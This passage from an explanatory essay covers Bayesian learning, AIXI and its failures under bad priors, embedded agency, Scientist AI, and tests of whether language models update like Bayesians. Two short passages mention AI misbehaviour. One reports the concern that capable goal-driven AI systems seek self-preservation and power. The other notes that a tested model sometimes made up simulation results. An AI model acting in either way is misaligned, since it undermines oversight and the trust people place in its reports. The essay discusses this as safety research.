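| 100 | 60.00 | 67.52 |

With seven or more rounds left, she should try the risky bet. Exploring is worthwhile because she can choose her later bets after seeing how the first one turned out, even though the formula has no separate term for curiosity.

### A measure of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned the quantity that AIXI maximises into a score for any agent. They wanted to capture the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If π is the agent's *policy*, meaning its rule for choosing an action after each possible history, its score is

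Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν), over all computable environments ν

Here K(ν) is the complexity of the environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the policy π's expected total reward in that environment, scaled between 0 and 1. In a ten-round betting game with only two environments, always betting safe scores 0.60, always betting risky scores 0.20, and AIXI's policy of trying the risky bet first scores 0.632.

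AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest weighted average score across environments, so no agent can beat it on that measure. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is not necessarily the best agent in every environment. If the hidden set is the even numbers, AIXI finishes the ten rounds with 5.4 points, while a player who never explores finishes with 6.

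The score is hard to use as a test because programs can only approach its value in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems right to me because, as Sterkenburg argued about prediction, a preference for short programs is not evidence that the world is simple. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for a system that has to be useful in ours.

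### What Hutter proved, and what a bad prior does to it

Hutter claimed in 2003 that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Besides having the highest weighted average, AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. As it follows its policy, its estimates of the reward it will get also converge on the true value. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which he showed to be superior to any other agent limited to *t* steps of computing time and *l* bits of program length. AIXItl's computing time is on the order of t × 2^l, so a limit of 100 bits would multiply *t* by about 10³⁰.

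Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that these guarantees are much weaker than they sound. Their main construction can be reproduced in the betting game by adding a third environment, a trap, in which the safe bet pays 0.6 as before but a single risky bet ends all winnings for good. Suppose the learner gives the trap a prior of 0.5 and halves the other two priors. Starting with the risky bet is now worth 0.34n − 0.24, which is less than 0.6n however long the game lasts, so she bets safe. The safe bet pays 0.6 in all three environments, so winning it leaves their probabilities unchanged, and she faces the same choice in the next round. If the set is the powers of two, she will never find out that the risky bet would have paid 1 point every time. Any prior above about 12 percent for the trap has this effect.

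Leike and Hutter proved that one can build such a trap around any computable policy, including "do nothing". Their *dogmatic prior* gives a high probability to an environment that behaves as the agent already expected while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy as long as its expected reward from doing so exceeds some small ε. This prior still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it counts as universal.

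The universal machine that produces this prior may count as natural under Rathmanner and Hutter's test, which requires a short translation to and from a reference machine. If it does, the test gives no reason to dismiss the prior as the product of an unnatural machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits if ε is 0.001. The length of the reverse translation depends on the complexity of the policy and ε, so it need not be long for a simple policy.

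A stranger example, the *indifference prior*, affects agents with a fixed lifetime. It comes from a machine on which every program starts with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them. The rewards, averaged over all such strings, don't depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss, because its shortest program must be longer than the agent's lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

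Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. The next symbol arrives whatever the learner predicted, and it counts against every hypothesis that gave it a low probability, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of errors. An agent's actions, however, determine which of its hypotheses it tests. The learner in the trap example predicts her 0.6 points perfectly, as the convergence result implies, but her hypotheses disagree only about a bet she never makes.

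The same weakness can appear when the agent's task is to predict. Suppose it earns 1 point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that plans only one cycle ahead succeeds, because the threat of later punishment can't influence it.

The claims that AIXI is optimal also suffer. Every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever a policy and a rival choose different actions, some computable environment gives reward forever after the policy's action and none after the rival's, so the rival does worse there. A high Legg–Hutter score is harder to get, but it depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights, and for any computable policy there is a machine that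 gives it nearly the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which is a substantial concession because Hutter had presented the theory as free of adjustable parameters.

Making the agent explore more would help. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to Bayesian planning, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. But it must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, will lose it a great deal of reward. The standard it meets is also strange, because an agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, when no better action remains. So I don't think the cautious learner in the betting game is making a mistake. If half of all such games were traps, she would be right to bet safely, and she can't find out whether this one is a trap without risking everything.

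### MC-AIXI, an early approximation

AIXI requires a sum over all programs and a search through all futures. Veness and colleagues replaced both to build MC-AIXI, the first practical agent based on the theory. MC-AIXI is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows which parts of the theory could be kept in an agent that runs on a real computer.

For the search, MC-AIXI simulates possible futures before each action and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. It needed between 250 and 25,000 simulations to play almost optimally, depending on the problem. For the sum, it uses context tree weighting, in which each hypothesis is a tree of questions about recent bits. The simplest tree predicts the next bit without looking at the past. In a larger tree, the first question is what the last bit was, the next may be what the bit before it was, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning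 via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the rule for mixing the trees. At each point, half the weight goes to stopping and half to asking another question, so larger trees get lower priors. With up to five questions in a row there are 458,330 possible trees, but the algorithm can update their whole mixture by revising only six points in one large tree for each new bit.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems whose rules it had to learn from experience. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Finding the gold earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85 percent of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safer loses 6.5 points on average, but after two reports that agree, it earns about 6.7. The agent played almost optimally after 25,000 cycles.

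It reached that level on eight of the nine problems. These included tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and a poker game with three cards. A small maze took 2,500 cycles, and the poker game took 5 million. The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, and nobody knows the best possible score for it.

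These results required two departures from the theory. The agent's hypotheses used at most the previous 96 bits, so it couldn't learn any pattern that depended on something earlier. And because the agent could plan only a few cycles ahead, its designers made it explore by acting at random while it was learning, rather than relying on Bayesian planning to decide when to explore. The probability of a random action started at 0.9 or more and gradually fell.

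### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change the player. A real machine is part of the world it is learning about, so its actions might damage its memory or rewrite its program, but AIXI assumes that its own policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment.

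This also undermines realizability. AIXI's hypotheses are the semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approach from below, and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than these environments. So when two AIXI agents share a world, neither agent's hypotheses include a world containing the other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that the convergence theorem then does not apply, so the two agents may never learn to predict each other.

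Agents with short lists of hypotheses can have the same difficulty. Suppose a woman and a man each write down a number. She wins if both numbers are odd or both are even, and he wins otherwise. Her list contains only opponents who always pick odd or always pick even, so she copies his last choice. His best reply is to alternate, which is not on her list. If she adds alternation, her best play changes and so does his, perhaps to another strategy she hasn't listed. The players need a hypothesis space that already contains the best replies of players who use it to end this cycle.

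### A grain of truth

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem in 1993. A player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with such beliefs learn to predict one another in a repeated game and come to play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But for years researchers could find only small classes of strategies that met the condition, and several proved that it could not be met under certain further assumptions.

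Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a large class by using an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can ask the oracle whether some program will output 1 with a probability above a given value, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the given value. This avoids a contradiction when a program tries the trick that Putnam used against universal learning machines, by asking whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half and then doing the opposite. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the true probability is exactly one half and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

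With such an oracle, the hypothesis space can include every computable environment and environments that contain other Bayesian agents with the same hypothesis space. This lets an agent consider other agents equal to itself, which AIXI cannot do.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The agents in the 2016 paper used *Thompson sampling*, which means picking one hypothesis at random according to the posterior, acting for a while as if it were true, and then picking again. The 2025 paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players approach equilibrium when they know the rules of a repeated game. When they don't know the game, the proof still needs Thompson sampling, which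 makes them explore more.

No program can be a reflective oracle. For some of these oracles, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it doesn't show when they have settled. A more serious problem is that all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

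### Agents that predict their own actions

Another approach has the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. The simplest version, which Wyeth and Hutter call *joint AIXI*, applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole record of actions and observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can, even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action.

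Their result is about the worst case. The troublesome sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Rescaling the predictor so that its probabilities always add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does. Environments that involve chance remain an open problem. The paper does more to establish which of AIXI's supposed failures are real than to repair them.

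Meulemans and colleagues go further by making each of their agent's hypotheses a whole "universe" that contains the agent. These hypotheses include all computable universes as well as universes containing agents of the same kind. One version of the theory uses reflective oracles, and another uses a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can predict worlds whose inhabitants use that same inductor. In both versions, the agent's own behaviour is among its hypotheses, so its predictions of itself and of similar agents converge on the truth.

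This changes how the agent makes decisions, because its action is now evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the agent is 90 percent sure the copy will make the same choice, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Under standard game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't *cause* its copy's choice, and defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is correct, so readers who think only causal effects should count will not consider this part of the theory a fix.

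The theory also has technical limitations. Agents that use the new inductor must all have the same prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Both versions are uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting better exploration methods to these agents for future work, so they haven't solved the problem of dogmatic priors.

### Sets of distributions in place of one prior

Infra-Bayesianism, associated with the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reduces how much of the world a hypothesis has to describe. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the learner might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a *set* of probability distributions and is true if the real distribution is in the set. In the number game, the learner might suspect that every second draw is a power of two but not know how her opponent picks the others. Her hypothesis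 can then include every possible way of picking them. This helps a learner inside a larger world, because she can learn the patterns she is able to identify without a complete model of everything else, including agents as complex as she is.

The learner then chooses the action whose *worst* expected reward over the set is highest. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains this rule with an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of one half, as she would if she knew that half the balls were red. People often treat the two urns differently. A learner who follows the rule and thinks only that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7 would pay at most 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is red, and at most 30 for one that pays 100 if it is black.

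The full theory adds a number to each distribution, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains. Roughly, the number tracks the reward the agent's plan would have earned in cases the evidence has since ruled out, so that updating doesn't give the agent a reason to abandon a good plan. The paper finds that such agents do better than standard ones in the worst case, which is the outcome their decision rule is designed to improve.

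Planning for the worst case doesn't help with exploration, though, and can make the problem worse. If the learner in the betting game thinks the probability of the trap could be anything from 0 to 50 percent, she values the risky bet as if that probability were 50 percent, so she never makes it.

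## Approximating Bayes with neural networks

The learner in the number game could calculate P(E), the denominator in Bayes's rule, by hand because she had only two hypotheses. No computer could calculate it if the hypotheses were every program shorter than 100 bits, so a general learner has to approximate. The obvious tool is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers measure its error on examples (the *loss*) and repeatedly change the weights a little to reduce it.

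Some researchers want to train a network specifically to approximate Bayes and to build a general AI around it. Others ask whether existing networks already approximate Bayes, although nobody designed them to.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its *world model* generates theories about what caused the data, and its *inference machine* answers questions by averaging over those theories. As in Solomonoff's theory, shorter hypotheses get higher priors, and the choice of language for stating them remains an open question.

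Averaging is most useful when theories disagree about a danger. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally short and fit the data equally well, but one gives a 40 percent chance of serious harm and the other gives none. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, because both have the same loss. Averaging them gives a 20 percent chance of serious harm, so anyone whose limit is 1 percent would reject the drug.

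Nobody can average over every theory for each question a user asks. Bengio and colleagues plan to use *amortised inference*, which does most of the calculation once, during a network's training, so that later answers are quick. One family of methods, GFlowNets, trains a network to write out theories piece by piece, with the aim of producing each theory with a probability proportional to a score, in this case prior times likelihood.

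After the draw of 16 in the number game, "even numbers" had a score of 0.0180 and "powers of two above 1" had 0.0167. In one common version of the method, the network also learns a constant Z, and training pushes it to satisfy this equation for each theory it tries:

Z × (probability of generating the theory) = prior × likelihood

The generating probabilities add up to 1, so if the equation holds for both sets, Z must be 0.0347. The network then generates "even numbers" 52 percent of the time and "powers of two" 48 percent of the time, matching their posterior probabilities. Z equals P(E), which the network has learned without adding up a list of hypotheses.

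The inference machine would learn largely from artificial data that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page. Playing well takes a large network, but the rules can be used to generate as many practice games as the network needs. They expect that learning to identify good theories will take much less real data than learning to answer questions directly, and that computing power would then become the main limit. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these inference methods only on short theories in particular domains.

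Limited computing power also affects the probability the system assigns to each theory. Quantum physics should in principle predict how a large molecule behaves, but the calculation is infeasible. A network that can only estimate the likelihood will tend to set it too low for quantum physics and favour a rougher chemical theory that is easier to apply. Bengio and colleagues think this is why we need chemistry and biology as well as physics. Unlike the exact posterior, a finite machine's "posterior" therefore depends partly on how much computation each theory takes to use.

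### Theories the network never tries

Suppose the GFlowNet in the number game has only ever generated "even numbers". It can set Z to 0.0180 and generate that theory with probability 1. The equation then holds for every theory it has generated, so its loss is zero. Its training contains no information that "powers of two" would have scored almost as well.

Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. The explorer can measure the height where he stands and may guess from the terrain where other peaks are, but he would have to visit every spot to be sure of finding them all. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least considers those, though it might still miss better ones.

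In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit organisation that is developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version. A network called the *Predictor* takes a statement and a context and gives the probability that the statement is true. Another network, the *Explainer*, suggests hidden facts that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how probable these are and averages over them.

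Like Solomonoff's convergence theorem, the formal version requires realizability. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that their causal models can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory. That is a good reason to think the system could express the correct model, but it doesn't show that the Explainer will ever propose it.

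They also assume that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior as training continues. From this they prove that the Predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. The result applies to the questions users are likely to ask, taken as a whole, so an unusual question may still get a confident wrong answer. And if the posterior is wrong, because the data are too few or the model class is misspecified, a perfectly trained Predictor will be wrong too.

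### Why its designers think it safer than an agent

AIXI chooses actions for the reward they bring. Bengio and colleagues worry that a capable system trained to pursue outcomes will try to preserve itself and gain power, because survival and power help with almost any goal. They also worry that a network trained to imitate human writing will pick up human drives, and their design tries to avoid both problems.

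To avoid imitation, Bengio and colleagues would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, the rewritten data would record only the fact that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Explainer must then include "the Earth is accelerating upward" among the possible explanations of why someone wrote it, and the Predictor can give that explanation a very low probability because it conflicts with the other data. A user could therefore ask whether something is true, instead of getting a prediction of what people would say about it. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

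To keep the Predictor from developing goals, the proposal requires *consequence invariance*, meaning that nobody may reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a bank forecaster were rewarded whenever its forecasts came true. It might learn to predict bank runs, because publishing such a prediction can cause one. The Predictor would instead train on a fixed set of past data. It could still estimate what would happen if someone published its forecast, but it would gain nothing from causing that outcome.

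The formal safety argument concerns harms that a single mistake could not cause. The system would use the Predictor to check its own outputs for danger, so a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many related questions at once. Consider all the predictors that random starting weights could produce, grouped by their loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C be the largest factor by which training could raise that fraction. Then

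probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The argument therefore depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues give plausible reasons to think so, mainly that training never searches for dangerous patterns, but they have no measurements. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

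*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that growing capability can go into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency. Much of the proposal's value would come from using the Predictor as a guardrail, which could block an agent's proposed action if the estimated harm was too high. The combined system would still be an agent, and the proof does not cover its safety.

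### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed as a theory of the brain, also replaces exact updating with an approximation, but for a system that acts. The agent adjusts an approximate posterior *q* to reduce *variational free energy*, which equals KL(q, posterior) − ln P(E). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. P(E) is fixed once the data are in, so reducing free energy brings *q* closer to the posterior, and the agent can calculate free energy without knowing either P(E) or the posterior. After the draw of 16 in the number game, a learner who kept her credences at 0.9 and 0.1 would have a free energy of 3.70, while the exact posterior of 0.52 and 0.48 gives the minimum, 3.36. The agent also chooses actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty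 or to bring about observations it prefers, and it represents these preferences as prior probabilities. The calculation needs a model that links hidden causes to observations, and in many applications the designer supplies that model.

### How training for prediction leads to Laplace's rule

Ordinary networks can come to approximate Bayes because the Bayesian prediction is the one that minimises their loss. Suppose engineers take 12,000 coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They toss each coin three times and train a network to predict the third toss from the first two. On average, they will get these results:

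| First two tosses | Number of coins | Third toss is heads | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.75 |
| One head, one tail | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Two tails | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.25 |

The fractions follow Laplace's rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2) for *h* heads in *n* tosses. Networks are usually trained to minimize logarithmic loss. After two heads, a network that always gives heads a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.56 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.65 for 0.9. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.75, although it is never explicitly given a prior or a set of hypotheses.

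The same holds for any mixture of tasks:

average loss of the network = average loss of the Bayesian prediction + average KL(Bayesian prediction, network's prediction)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the network makes the Bayesian prediction. The mixture of tasks acts as the prior, so if most of the 12,000 coins had been fair, two heads would have moved the best prediction much less. This result holds at the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach if it is too small or its training stops too early.

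Researchers tested this idea on small networks before they turned to large language models. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on many prediction tasks and on "bandit" tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in that one system could approximately simulate the other. In 2022, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced *prior-fitted networks*. They drew artificial data sets from a chosen prior and trained a network to predict values missing from them, so that it could make an approximately Bayesian prediction for a new data set in one pass. Researchers at Google DeepMind then trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. The distribution of these outputs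 was intended to approximate Solomonoff's prior.

### Matching Bayes without a list of hypotheses

Laplace's rule uses only the number of heads and the number of tosses. A network could store those two counts, with no list of possible biases, and still make the same predictions as a learner who updated the probability of every bias by Bayes's rule.

De Finetti's theorem explains how this is possible. If the probability a predictor gives to a sequence never depends on the order of its items (the sequence is *exchangeable*), its predictions are those of a Bayesian learner with some prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes how to recover that learner's posterior from the predictions alone.

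Suppose a predictor that follows Laplace's rule has been given two tosses, both heads. We can draw a third toss using its predicted probability of 0.75 for heads, add the result to its input, and repeat this for thousands of tosses. The fraction of heads converges, but to a different value each time we run the experiment. It converges to a value above one half in 87.5 percent of runs, which matches the posterior probability that the coin favours heads. The predictor therefore has a posterior in the sense that its predictions imply one, whether or not any part of the network represents it.

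A learner with an explicit list of hypotheses can notice that one is missing and add it, but a network may have no place to add one. Its designers can retrain it on a different mixture of tasks, but they have to choose the mixture.

### Coins from outside the training mixture

Suppose all the training coins landed heads either 30 or 70 percent of the time, and the trained network then sees a fair coin land heads 55 times in 100 tosses. There are 10 more heads than tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 percent coin by 7/3, so the odds are about 4,800 to 1. If the network matches Bayes, it will predict heads with a probability of 0.70. It would then be making the same kind of mistake as the learner who became certain of "even numbers" because she had never considered "even squares".

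*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes a related criticism of meta-trained agents, which act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known". People, by contrast, often behave more cautiously when they don't know the odds. The paper changes the training so that agents, unlike Bayes-optimal ones, also respond to their lack of knowledge.

The fair coin produces sequences that could have occurred in training. But if the engineers trained the network only on sequences of up to 100 tosses and then gave it a sequence of 10,000, the loss would never have measured its answers to such inputs. The network might extend Laplace's rule correctly or fail completely, and we can't tell which from the argument about minimising the loss.

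### Testing language models for exchangeable predictions

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its training text mixes many subjects and tasks, so the coin argument suggests that the model should use the earlier text to infer what kind of text it is continuing. This might explain *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without its weights changing. Several researchers have described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference.

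Falck and colleagues tested this description using the *martingale property*. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian's prediction for a later item must equal her prediction for the next one, because imagining the items in between gives her no new information. After two heads, Laplace's rule gives the third toss a 0.75 chance of heads. For the fourth toss, averaging over the possible results of the third gives 0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5, which is also 0.75. A model violates this property if its average prediction drifts as it generates imaginary data, since that data contains no new evidence.

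Each model received 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time, and continued the sequence many times. The benchmark was a Bayesian with the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 further tosses, more models drifted outside it. In a harder test with 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which failed other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a written list of patients with and without a symptom and a disease.

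Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence is strong against one version of the claim that it is, in which the models treat such data as exchangeable and update correctly. But a Bayesian who thinks order might matter doesn't have to pass the test. After heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails, she may reasonably expect heads on the next toss and tails on the one after. A model trained on human text has seen many such patterns. Small errors also accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step has a 63 percent chance of going wrong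 at least once in 100 steps. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to teach language models to update better on new evidence. In each of the five rounds of their task, an assistant recommends one of three new flights to a traveller, then sees which one the traveller prefers. The traveller's choices depend on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each preference has five possible strengths, so there are at most 625 combinations, few enough for a program to calculate the Bayesian recommendation easily.

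The researchers trained one copy of each model on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another copy on the right answers, the flights the traveller actually preferred. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copy of Gemma 2 trained on the Bayesian program agreed with it 84 percent of the time, and the copy trained on the right answers agreed with it 69 percent of the time. The original model's agreement was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. By the coin argument, enough training on the right answers should also lead to nearly Bayesian predictions. The gap suggests that actual training can fall well short of that. An early right answer depends on preferences the traveller has not yet revealed, whereas the Bayesian recommendation depends only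 on the evidence so far.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then partly decoded a probability distribution over the strengths of each preference from activity in the models' middle layers. To find out whether the models used this information, they replaced part of the activity with a pattern typical of another preference. They scored each model by how often its recommendation changed when the Bayesian one would change and stayed the same when it wouldn't. The copy trained on the Bayesian program scored 77 percent, and the other copy scored 52 percent, which is close to chance.

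Changing the activity at a single point had no effect. The researchers had to change it across eight layers and more than 30 pieces of text, so the information seems to be spread out. When they fed the decoded probabilities into an ordinary program that calculated the best flight, agreement with the Bayesian recommendation rose only from 84 to 86 percent for the copy trained on the Bayesian program. For the other copy it rose from 69 to 78 percent, so that model contained information it didn't fully use.

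These experiments go beyond matching outputs and show that something like a posterior exists inside one model and affects its choices. But it can represent only the preferences that Tsvilodub and colleagues built into the task, and they have not yet tested whether the result extends to other tasks.

### Do models prefer simple explanations?

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested seven language models on invented worlds with made-up kinds of creatures. Each question gave facts and observations but left out one or more general rules or category memberships, which the model had to guess. In an example with familiar animals, the best explanation might be that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals. A clumsier answer replaces the rule about rodents with separate rules for rats and squirrels and adds that all cats are hairy, so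 it uses five hypotheses instead of three to explain the same observations.

Sun and Saparov score an answer by how many times, on average, each of its hypotheses helps to explain an observation. The best answer uses three hypotheses nine times, an average of 3. The clumsy one uses five hypotheses ten times, an average of 2, so its score is two thirds of the best. When a question had one missing hypothesis and a shallow hierarchy of creatures, all the models generally gave the simplest answer more than 80 percent of the time. They did much worse when the hierarchy was deeper and several hypotheses were missing. In most cases their answers could still explain the observations but were not the simplest. Worked examples and training on problems with checkable answers helped moderately.

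Bayes's rule allows any coherent prior, including one that favours complicated explanations. But this preference would be a problem for a system like Scientist AI if the system used a language model to propose its theories. A simplicity prior can assign a lower probability to a needlessly complicated theory, but it can favour a simpler one only if the language model has proposed it too.

### Working out the posterior in writing

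Current models can also reason in writing before they answer, so they don't have to produce a posterior in one step. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much this helps. They generated five fictional worlds, so the model could not have learned the facts in training. Each world had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior, the rules connecting each class to the experimental results, and the results so far. It then had to state the posterior and choose the next experiment.

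Without written reasoning, all five models failed. By the end, the probability they gave to the true class was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian who chose her own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models capable of it came very close to the exact posterior, and one version of Gemma 4 performed as well as the ideal Bayesian. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. The models usually kept checking a correct answer long after finding it.

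In a harder version of the problem, no formula gives the likelihoods exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but it could not run one and sometimes made up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal Bayesian.

Unlike the coin network, which imitates Bayes only for its training mixture, a model that writes out the calculation can apply Bayes's rule to a world it has never seen. But in these worlds, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the information needed to calculate the likelihoods.

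Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities may be inconsistent across conversations. They asked about related future events and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the answers allowed one in almost every test. When they asked the questions together, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. They recommend keeping an explicit record of an AI scientist's credences so that they stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

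Another of their tests was a game of Twenty Questions about animals, with no fixed list of hypotheses. They compared each model's probabilities with those calculated by applying Bayes's rule to the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. One version of Gemma 4 with reasoning stayed mostly consistent with Bayes's rule for up to ten questions. After every answer, the procedure removed some animals from the list and added new ones, which Filbry and colleagues call a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating.

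## Detecting that no hypothesis fits, and admitting a new one

The procedure in the Twenty Questions game added animals to the list after every answer, whether or not they were needed. A learner who wants to add hypotheses only when necessary has to notice when the true hypothesis is missing from her list. She can't tell this from her posterior, which is how the learner who had never considered "even squares" became certain of "even numbers".

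### The least bad hypothesis

*Misspecification* is the failure of realizability, when every hypothesis in the space is false. Updating then tends to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth. To measure the distance, take the true probability of an observation, divide it by the probability the hypothesis gives, and average the logarithm of this ratio over many observations. If that average is *d*, then after *n* observations the posterior is roughly proportional to

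prior × e^(−n × d)

Suppose the hidden set is "even squares" and the learner has listed only "even numbers" and "square numbers". The true probability of each number drawn is 1/5. Under "even numbers" it is 1/50, so *d* is ln 10, or 2.3. Under "square numbers" it is 1/10, so *d* is ln 2, or 0.7. Each draw multiplies the odds in favour of "square numbers" by 5, and the learner soon becomes almost certain of it, much as Tenenbaum's model would.

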